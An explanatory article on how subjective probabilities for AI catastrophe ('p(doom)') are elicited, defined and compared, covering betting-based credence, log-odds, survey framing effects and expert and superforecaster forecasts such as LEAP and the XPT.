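# Subjective Probabilities for AI Outcomes: Eliciting, Comparing and Weighing the Odds That Individual Forecasters Give

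## What it means to put odds on an AI outcome

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Researchers, executives, professional forecasters and commentators now give such numbers for the possible consequences of artificial intelligence, including human extinction. There is no record of past cases to show how often such outcomes happen, so people rely on judgment. Published answers to roughly the same question range from below one in a million to above 99%.

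The practice of putting odds on AI outcomes gained wide public attention in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, then posted that people there do believe AI could kill all humans. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger's line that made the news: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, noted that Hubinger also called current risks low and tied the figure to a future without proper safeguards.

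The next day, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the figure. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also said in the interview that an answer of only 1% would be silly, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技. Two weeks later, on a podcast, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20%. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Huang as saying, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science."

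The two men disagree about less than the exchange suggests. Hinton had already told CNN in August that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, so both accept that the 10% doesn't come from a calculation. They disagree about whether such a number can mean anything definite and whether anyone should listen to it. The theory of subjective probability provides a fairly complete answer to the first question but much less help with the second.

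### A belief as the price of a bet

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed that a probability is a person's assessment of how likely an event is, given the evidence that person has. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* contrasts this with the older "logical" view, on which a body of evidence fixes one rational degree of belief for everybody. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti went further and held that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense. On de Finetti's view, Huang's complaint would apply to every probability. A critic can still make the more serious form of the complaint, that the evidence behind a particular number is thin.

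The theory uses bets to measure a person's private assessment. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* gives the example of a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone whose degree of belief in rain is *x* expects a payoff of *x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0 = £*x*, so the highest price they should pay reveals their belief. Someone who would pay at most 10p has a credence of 0.1. In general, a buyer pays *qS* for a bet with stake *S*, gains *S* − *qS* if the event happens and loses *qS* if it does not. De Finetti equated the degree of belief with *q*, the betting quotient, provided the person would take either side of the bet at that price.

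Some sets of betting prices guarantee a loss. Suppose a person gives an event a probability of 0.51 and also gives 0.51 to the event not happening. That person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. The two bets cost $1.02 together and exactly one will return $1, so the person loses 2 cents either way. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives this example. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a net loss.

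De Finetti called degrees of belief incoherent if they expose their holder to such a book, and coherent otherwise. Coherence amounts to obeying the ordinary rules of probability: no value lies below 0 or above 1, a logical certainty gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The encyclopedia's full entry, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, shows for each rule how a bookmaker can profit from a person who breaks it. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss to a person who obeys all the rules, given some restrictions on which bets count.

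Philosophers dispute how much this proves. A person with incoherent odds can decline to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that such odds also make a certain gain possible, because the bookmaker would lose if the two swapped sides on every bet. The argument works better as a test of consistency, and Ramsey and de Finetti themselves regarded incoherence as a form of inconsistency. A person who values a certain dollar at $1.02 has made a mistake even if they never bet. Bets on human extinction add another difficulty, because a winning buyer cannot collect. A purely self-interested person should therefore pay nothing for such a bet, however likely they think extinction is. The price has to be hypothetical, the amount a person would pay if somebody could settle the bet and the winner could spend the money.

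Coherence is also a weak requirement. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, one of the figures listed in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). A person who gives the same event 0.01%, and its absence 99.99%, is just as coherent. A middleman could buy the $1 bet from the sceptic for a hundredth of a cent, sell it to Yampolskiy for 99.99 cents and keep the difference, yet neither customer would have accepted a certain loss, and each would think the price fair. Their odds could be arbitrarily far apart and both people would still be coherent. The rules govern only how one person's probabilities fit together. How well stated probabilities match the frequency of events is a separate property, called calibration.

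### One belief on three scales

An event's odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which in this case is −0.95 in base 10. An even chance has log-odds of 0, less likely events have negative log-odds, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

Odds are the natural unit for updating a belief. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new should multiply their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the event is coming divided by its probability if the event is not. On a logarithmic scale, this multiplication becomes addition. In the table, four forecasters receive the same piece of evidence, which is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

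| Probability before | Odds before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 | −2.00 | 0.99% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 | +0.05 | 52.6% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +2.00 | +3.00 | 99.9% |

All four forecasters move one unit in log-odds. In percentage points, the forecaster at 10% moves by 43 and the forecaster at 0.1% by less than 1, so someone who looked only at the percentages might call the second one stubborn. Percentages also hide differences near the ends of the scale. Less than one point separates 99% from 99.99%, but the odds differ about a hundredfold, and a person would need evidence of that strength to move from one to the other. The table assumes that the four agree on how strong the evidence is, though in practice they often don't.

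### Numbers, ranges and distributions

Few of the figures in the September dispute were single probabilities. Hubinger gave a lower bound, Hinton gave a range, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a range of 10% to 25%. A range can also be interpreted in terms of betting. A person who holds 10% to 20% would buy the $1 bet for less than 10 cents, sell it for more than 20, and refuse to trade in between. Hinton's remarks to the BBC are consistent under this interpretation, because a person can be sure that 1% is too low and have no idea how to choose between 10% and 20%.

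A probability distribution carries more information than a single probability. It spreads a person's belief over all the possible dates of an event, or all the possible sizes of a quantity, and a probability "within a decade" is one point read off it. The probability that an event has happened cannot fall as the deadline moves later, so a person who gives a lower figure for a later deadline is incoherent. But a single point does not determine the rest of the curve. A 10% probability within a decade is compatible with 10% over all time, if the danger passes once the decade is over, or with about 27% over three decades, if each decade brings the same risk to those who survived the last.

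A single percentage can hide a change in a forecaster's views about timing. Hinton told the BBC that the likely time to a catastrophe, which Hinton had put at 30 to 50 years and later at 10 to 20, may now be 10 years or less. Yet Hinton's public estimate of the odds of catastrophe in the "coming decades" is still 10% to 20%, so someone who saw only that estimate wouldn't know that Hinton now thinks a catastrophe could come sooner.

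Harford describes an example with several points on the curve, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. The questions vary both the deadline and the size of the harm, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The Outlook includes smaller disasters partly because people can observe them, and they may provide evidence about the larger ones.

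### Who gives the odds

Domain experts are people a study recruits for their professional knowledge of the subject. For example, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. In Scribner's chart, their answers range from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

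Superforecasters are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a few years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built this line of research on forecasts that have a deadline and can be checked against something objective. The Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI to both experts and superforecasters, first in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and since 2025 in a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

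Laboratory staff such as Hubinger work with systems that the public has not seen, but it is hard to say whether their ties to an employer raise or lower the odds they give. Huang has suggested that some of the alarm serves to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Coxon's account, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, is that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and express fear in private, which suggests that their public statements understate their concern. Independent writers, who publish their odds on blogs and podcasts, have no employer in the field, but in most cases no institution has checked their competence.

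A forecaster described as "outside the mainstream" may be an outlier, an outsider or both. An outlier gives odds far from those of most experts and forecasting panels, in either direction. An outsider lacks recognised standing in the field, whatever odds that person gives. Hinton has standing, and his estimate is close to Amodei's and to the roughly 20% that Elon Musk has given. Yampolskiy also has standing, but his estimate of 99.99% makes him an outlier. A superforecaster who has never worked on AI and whose estimate is near the middle of a panel's is an outsider but not an outlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky was both in the 2000s, when he was a self-taught writer with no degree and nearly alone in treating advanced AI as a threat to human survival. His odds are still far from the centre, but his standing has changed, and many people who work on AI safety today would object to calling him an outsider.

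### p(doom) and the questions it raises

The informal name for these numbers is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The term goes back at least to 2010, when Tim Tyler used it in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. Tyler was criticising organisations that raise money to prevent doom, arguing that they have a motive to overstate its probability. AI safety researchers were using the term in earnest by 2021, and it spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It has never had a fixed meaning. Scribner writes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

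Anyone reading such an estimate first has to ask what question the forecaster was answering. Journalists covering the September dispute did not always report this precisely. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten-year deadline, Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and 凤凰网科技 credited the estimate to Coxon. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while Scribner's report of Huang's interview gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse.

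Differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. LeCun and Yampolskiy both know the technology and can read the same research, yet they remain far apart, and it is not obvious why they do or whether they should.

Huang would use past performance to decide whose odds deserve attention, and he calls the record of those who warn of disaster "literally horrible". Hinton replied in October that the figure was meant to point to a serious risk, never as a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His reply is persuasive only if the 10% deserves some trust, and coherence alone doesn't make it trustworthy.

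## How the question shapes the answer

Different odds show a disagreement only if the forecasters answered the same question, and people who quote odds on AI often compare answers to different questions. The questions can differ in the event, the deadline, the assumptions, the form of the answer, and even whether they ask for a prediction of the event at all. These differences can affect the answer more than anything the forecasters know about AI. In one experiment, the median estimate of extinction risk among members of the public fell by a factor of 750,000 after researchers changed the answer format and added a list of rare events for comparison.

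### The event

People use "doom" for several outcomes, which need separate definitions. In the XPT, the four-month tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Mass death usually means the death of more than 10% of humanity. Permanent loss of control means that humans can never again decide their own future, though everyone may still be alive.

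Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, arrives by 2100. The forecaster also gives a 25% chance that humans lose control if AGI arrives, and a 30% chance that loss of control leads to extinction. The chance of losing control by 2100 is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, and the chance of extinction by this route is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If an interviewer asks for this person's p(doom), 25%, 20% and 6% are all honest answers. A journalist who asked three people with exactly this view could get all three answers and report a fourfold disagreement.

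Mass death and AI takeover can each happen without the other. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people while humans stayed in charge of their AI systems, and an AI takeover could leave nearly everyone alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much a forecast can depend on which outcome the question describes. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The organisers had cleared the definition with some of the concerned side, but one commenter who expects an AI takeover objected that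 it covered only about a quarter of the risk they had in mind, because they saw no reason why a takeover would shrink the economy or the population that far. Someone with that view who gave 5% in the study would give about 20% for takeover.

Some surveys combine the outcomes in one question. In one such survey, a self-selected group gave a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Several respondents pointed out that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survive. Answers to separate questions are not always consistent either. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from humans failing to control AI was 10%, while the median for human extinction from AI in general was 5%. The organiser found this odd, but different people had answered the two questions, and each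 median was close to the boundary between two popular round numbers.

The word "catastrophe" can also refer to much smaller events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would therefore count even if it killed no one.

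The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave of LEAP, reports one panel's forecasts for AI harms of different severity. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, the median for the same date was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

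| Study | What counts | Deadline | Median or group forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
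| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptical) |
| Karger and colleagues, XPT | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

Even a careful definition can exclude an event most readers would count. Experts in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models.

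### The deadline

A probability over ten years and a probability over a century are hard to compare by eye. The usual method is to convert both to a yearly rate. If the chance of the event is *h* in every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability over the whole period, gives

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

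Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year. The AI experts in the XPT gave 3% for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, which is about 0.04% a year. The raw percentages differ by a factor of three, but the yearly rates differ by a factor of 27. Over 78 years, a risk of 1.05% a year would compound to 56%.

Hubinger may well not believe that, and a constant rate is a poor model of this particular risk. Earthquakes strike a region at a fairly steady rate, but an AI takeover requires AI systems capable of one, so the yearly risk should be close to zero until developers build them and may then rise steeply. The risk could fall again later, either because people have learned to make the systems safe or because dangerous systems have had every opportunity to do harm and haven't done any.

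The forecasts in LEAP's ninth wave partly follow this pattern. If AI progress is slow, the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. The formula can be applied to each period separately, counting only the worlds that have had no catastrophe by the start of that period.

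| Period | Yearly risk, slow progress | Yearly risk, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

If progress is slow, the risk more than doubles after 2030 and falls back after 2050. If progress is rapid, the risk starts high and halves in the second half of the century. These rates are approximate, because the median expert for 2030 may not be the median expert for 2100, but they clearly change over time.

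Members of the public don't seem to assume a constant rate either. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, found median estimates of human extinction from any cause of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Extrapolating from the 50-year estimate at a constant rate would give about 2% over 100 years and 10% over 500, which is half or less of the medians respondents gave.

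### The condition

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. The two LEAP figures for 2100 are conditional. The 2% figure assumes a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers. The 10% figure assumes a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Neither figure is the experts' overall probability of a catastrophe. To get that, a forecaster has to multiply each figure by the probability of its scenario and add the results. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would get 6%.

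The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the medians for 2030 differ by a factor of more than twelve. Speed may not explain the whole increase, because a world in which AI progresses rapidly may differ in other ways, such as how much governments regulate it. But in their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

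The share of catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI also depends on the scenario. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, the share was roughly 30%. A headline saying that experts consider AI the greatest threat to humanity this century would therefore be accurate only if it specified rapid progress.

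Journalists easily drop conditions because the sentence still makes sense without them. Hubinger's 10% assumed that proper safeguards were absent, and most of the headlines left that out. Conditions on dates are even easier to miss, as in the most recent LEAP forecast for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

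The experts' 50% probability of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely, so the unconditional probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts the unconditional median at about 2057. A more exact figure would require each expert's own pair of answers, because the product of two medians is not generally the median of the products.

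An error of seven years is modest, but the error grows as the event becomes less likely. A sceptic who gave AGI only a 40% chance this century could also answer 2050 to the second question, yet would have no unconditional median before 2100. If a survey published only the conditional date, readers couldn't distinguish the sceptic from others who answered 2050.

The same method works for smaller events. LEAP's experts give a 62% chance that the 50-death or $100 billion event will occur by 2050, and a 50% chance that, if it occurs, it will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance that it will happen by 2035.

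### The form of the answer

The most striking evidence that the form of a question affects the answer comes from a public survey that ran alongside the XPT. The respondents were 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to an account by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

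In a follow-up, researchers gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for any cause fell by 5.9 units in base-10 log-odds. These respondents had received a list of examples, but to justify a change that large by Bayes' rule, they would have needed evidence about 800,000 times as likely to appear if humanity survives as if it goes extinct.

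The surveys differed in both format and examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. People usually see percentages in contexts such as elections, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in contexts such as lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may choose a number that sounds extremely unlikely in the format they are given. The examples alone could produce the same result, since most of the numbers a respondent had just read might have been tiny. One commenter proposed separating the two effects by writing rare events as percentages in one version and everyday events as "1 in X" in the other.

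Research on how people read risks supports the idea that format has some effect of its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 guide, reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a statement that 1 in 20 people will be affected. If "1 in 20" sounds worse than 5%, someone expressing the same level of worry will need a smaller probability in the "1 in 20" format. That explains the direction of the change but hardly its size. The guide recommends giving a figure in more than one format, and it finds frequencies more useful than percentages for risks below 1%.

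The follow-up covered only the public, so it doesn't show how much experts' answers would have changed. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect for experts, most of whom had already thought about the question, and for superforecasters, who are used to converting between formats. That seems plausible, but a critic correctly replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the conclusions, since it would be the difference between 5% and roughly 1 in 15,000. Most of the public respondents probably had no number in mind before they were asked, so neither median looks like a settled belief.

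Forecasts of dates raise a similar problem. A researcher can name a year and ask how likely the event is by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. The answers should agree, so a person who gives a 50% chance by 2047 should also answer 2047 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 report on a survey of AI researchers, found that the form of the question affected the answers to every prediction question. Earlier work gave no clear guidance on which form produced better forecasts.

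AI Impacts therefore gave each form to half of the 2,778 researchers in its later survey, in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, to which the analysts fitted a gamma curve. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it will usually miss some of the three points slightly. It also rises from zero towards 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens. A respondent who thought there was a 20% chance that machines would never do every task still gets a curve that approaches 100%. LEAP avoids this problem in its AGI question by asking separately for the chance that the event happens and for its date.

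Wording also had a larger effect in the 2023 survey. Researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so read literally, the second milestone should come no later than the first, though some people dispute that a job is only a bundle of tasks. A journalist could have quoted either year from the same survey as the date when experts expected AI to replace human work.

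These dates have now passed, but researchers still split respondents this way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey of AI researchers and the public, gave each respondent either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, still lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the single median year with a range, which for full automation in the 2023 survey runs from 2048 to 2103.

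### From three answers to a curve

For quantities and dates, LEAP asks for quantiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and the 50th percentile is the median. One question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The experts' typical median was 18%, and their typical 25th percentile was 9%. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9% is 75% sure that the share will be at least 9%. Knowing this is more useful to a cautious planner than knowing the median alone.

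A forecaster's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles divide the possible outcomes into four ranges with a quarter of the probability in each, but they don't determine how the probability is spread within a range. To draw a full curve, an analyst chooses a family of curves and adjusts the parameters until the curve passes through or near the three points. Murphy and colleagues use experts' quantile answers to estimate a pooled distribution, which represents the outcomes that the average expert predicts. From this they calculate that 49% of the variation in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

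The experts' answers fix the middle of such a curve fairly well, but the tails depend heavily on the chosen family. For the AGI dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065, a bell curve with the same median and distance between the quartiles puts about 11% of the probability before the survey took place. A lognormal curve that starts in 2026 avoids this, but its long right tail puts about 8% after 2100, although the question assumed that AGI would arrive by then. An analyst can cut off the impossible part or choose a family with the right limits. Either way, a statement such as "experts see a 5% chance of AGI by 2032" may describe the analyst's curve more than anything an expert wrote down.

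Quantiles are also harder to explain than probabilities. In an online experiment with 1,147 people, some participants gave percentiles that went down where they should have gone up, which suggests that they had misunderstood the task. Experts may make such mistakes less often, but both they and the people who write the questions can still misread them.

### Predicting the event or predicting the panel

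The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the first release of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world most like the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of one most like the slow scenario. But the experts had been asked to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

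A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In LEAP's case, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, while the single most likely share is 10%. The expert could therefore answer 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on whether they read the question as asking for the most likely share, their own probability or the expected share.

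Two critics pointed this out on an online forum, and the institute corrected the paper. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction could not fix the data, because many respondents had probably made the same mistake as the report. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

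The institute's researchers chose this design partly because nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid", whereas anyone can count votes in 2030, which lets the researchers reward accurate answers. They also argued that a panel's judgment is more trustworthy than that of one stubborn member, and that the error did not affect the report's main findings. The last point is fair, since this was one question out of 18. Still, it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and asking each expert separately for their own probability would have removed most of the ambiguity.

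Respondents also had to choose the best match out of three, so the "slow" share includes worlds with much less progress than the slow scenario describes. One of the critics put the chance of AI gaining even the capabilities in that scenario by 2030 well below 0.1%. According to one of the paper's authors, some panellists thought AI already had them. When readers disagree this much about what a paragraph means, their answers to a question about it will differ even if they expect the same future.

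The error matters for the risk forecasts too. Combining the 2% and 10% from Wave 9 into one overall probability requires weights for the scenarios, and the 28% and 23% are unsuitable because forecasters weren't asked for probabilities when they gave them. The AGI question in Wave 8 did ask for a probability, but the event was that more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that AGI exists, and a forecaster could expect them to be late in noticing.

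### Making two figures comparable

Hubinger's 10% and LEAP's 10% under rapid progress look the same in a headline. A reader can compare these, or any other two estimates, in five steps.

1. Write out both events and check whether one includes the other. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans, and LEAP's experts about the death of more than 10%. The second event is easier to reach, so a coherent forecaster should give it at least as high a probability over the same period.
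2. Move both figures to the same deadline. Use the forecaster's own intermediate figures where they exist, and the constant-rate formula only where they don't. LEAP's medians of 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 imply about 2% by September 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends.
3. List what each forecaster assumed. Hubinger assumed a lack of proper safeguards and LEAP's experts assumed rapid progress. Without a probability for each assumption, the figures have to remain conditional.
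4. Check the form of each answer. Hubinger gave a lower bound in a post, while LEAP's figure is a median, so about half the experts gave a higher one. For very small risks, find out whether people answered in percentages or as "1 in X", and what examples they saw first.
5. Make sure that both numbers are probabilities of the event, and that neither is a share of votes or a point on a curve that an analyst fitted. Both figures pass, although the 2% from step 2 is an interpolation.

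On this comparison, Hubinger's ten-year risk is at least five times LEAP's, and it is for the more extreme event.

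## Measuring how far apart forecasters are

Hubinger's ten-year risk of 10% is five times LEAP's, which is about 2%. Besides this ratio, the gap can also be correctly expressed as 8 percentage points or as 0.74 units in base-10 log-odds. For other pairs of forecasts, the choice of measure affects which gap is wider, and sometimes whether a gap has grown or shrunk.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

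Take a probability *p* and a larger one, *q*. The difference in percentage points is *q* − *p*, and the ratio is *q* / *p*. The distance in log-odds is

log₁₀[*q* / (1 − *q*)] − log₁₀[*p* / (1 − *p*)],

which is the logarithm of the odds ratio, the larger odds divided by the smaller. A distance of 1 means that the odds differ tenfold.

| Pair | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio | Distance in log-odds |
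|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 0.91 |
| 50% and 90% | 40 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001% and 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 200 | 2.30 |
| 0.12% and 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 208 | 2.32 |

Similar evidence would move a person from 0.38% to 3% or from 50% to 90%, although the second gap is 15 times as wide in percentage points. Evidence that is eight times as probable if the event is coming as if it is not would take a person at 0.38% to 3.0%, and a person at 50% to 89%. The bottom two rows show a more extreme case, where gaps of a fiftieth of a percentage point and twenty percentage points are almost the same distance in log-odds.

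Percentage points suit decisions, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability times the damage it would do. But a gap between two forecasters matters to a decision when the break-even probability lies inside it, so a wide gap can matter less than a narrow one. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely and costs 1% of the value the catastrophe would destroy. The break-even probability is then 1%, so someone at 3% should pay for the precaution and someone at 0.38% should not, while people at 50% and 90% should both pay.

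Whether a large ratio matters can also depend on the stakes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster research against its dangers, derives yearly risks from the XPT forecasts. The domain experts' forecasts imply a mortality risk 18 times as high as the superforecasters' and an extinction risk 143 times as high. The difference in mortality risk has little effect on the value of faster science, because both groups' figures are too low to change it much. But the difference in extinction risk may matter a lot to anyone who thinks humanity otherwise has a long and prosperous future.

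Ratios of probabilities are convenient for comparing forecasts of rare events, and they nearly equal odds ratios when the probabilities are below a few percent. At higher probabilities they become misleading, because they depend on whether the question is about the event happening or not happening. Forecasts of 50% and 90% that a catastrophe happens differ by a factor of 1.8. The same forecasts imply chances of avoiding it of 50% and 10%, which differ by a factor of 5. The distance in log-odds is the same for both versions of the question.

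Log-odds are the best choice for questions about evidence and persuasion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group moved from 25% to 20% and the sceptical group from 0.1% to 0.12%. In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the institute, describes the initial gap both as 250-fold and as about 25 percentage points. Measured in percentage points, the gap narrowed by a fifth, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. Measured in log-odds, it narrowed by 8%, and about two-fifths of the change came from the sceptics.

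### Comparing whole curves

For dates and quantities, one measure that uses the full forecast is the area between two cumulative curves. A cumulative curve *F*(*t*) gives the probability that the event has happened by time *t*. If another forecaster's curve is *G*(*t*), the area is

∫ |*F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)| d*t*.

The height of the gap is a probability and its width is a number of years, so its area is in years. Statisticians call this area the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move along the time axis to turn one forecast into the other.

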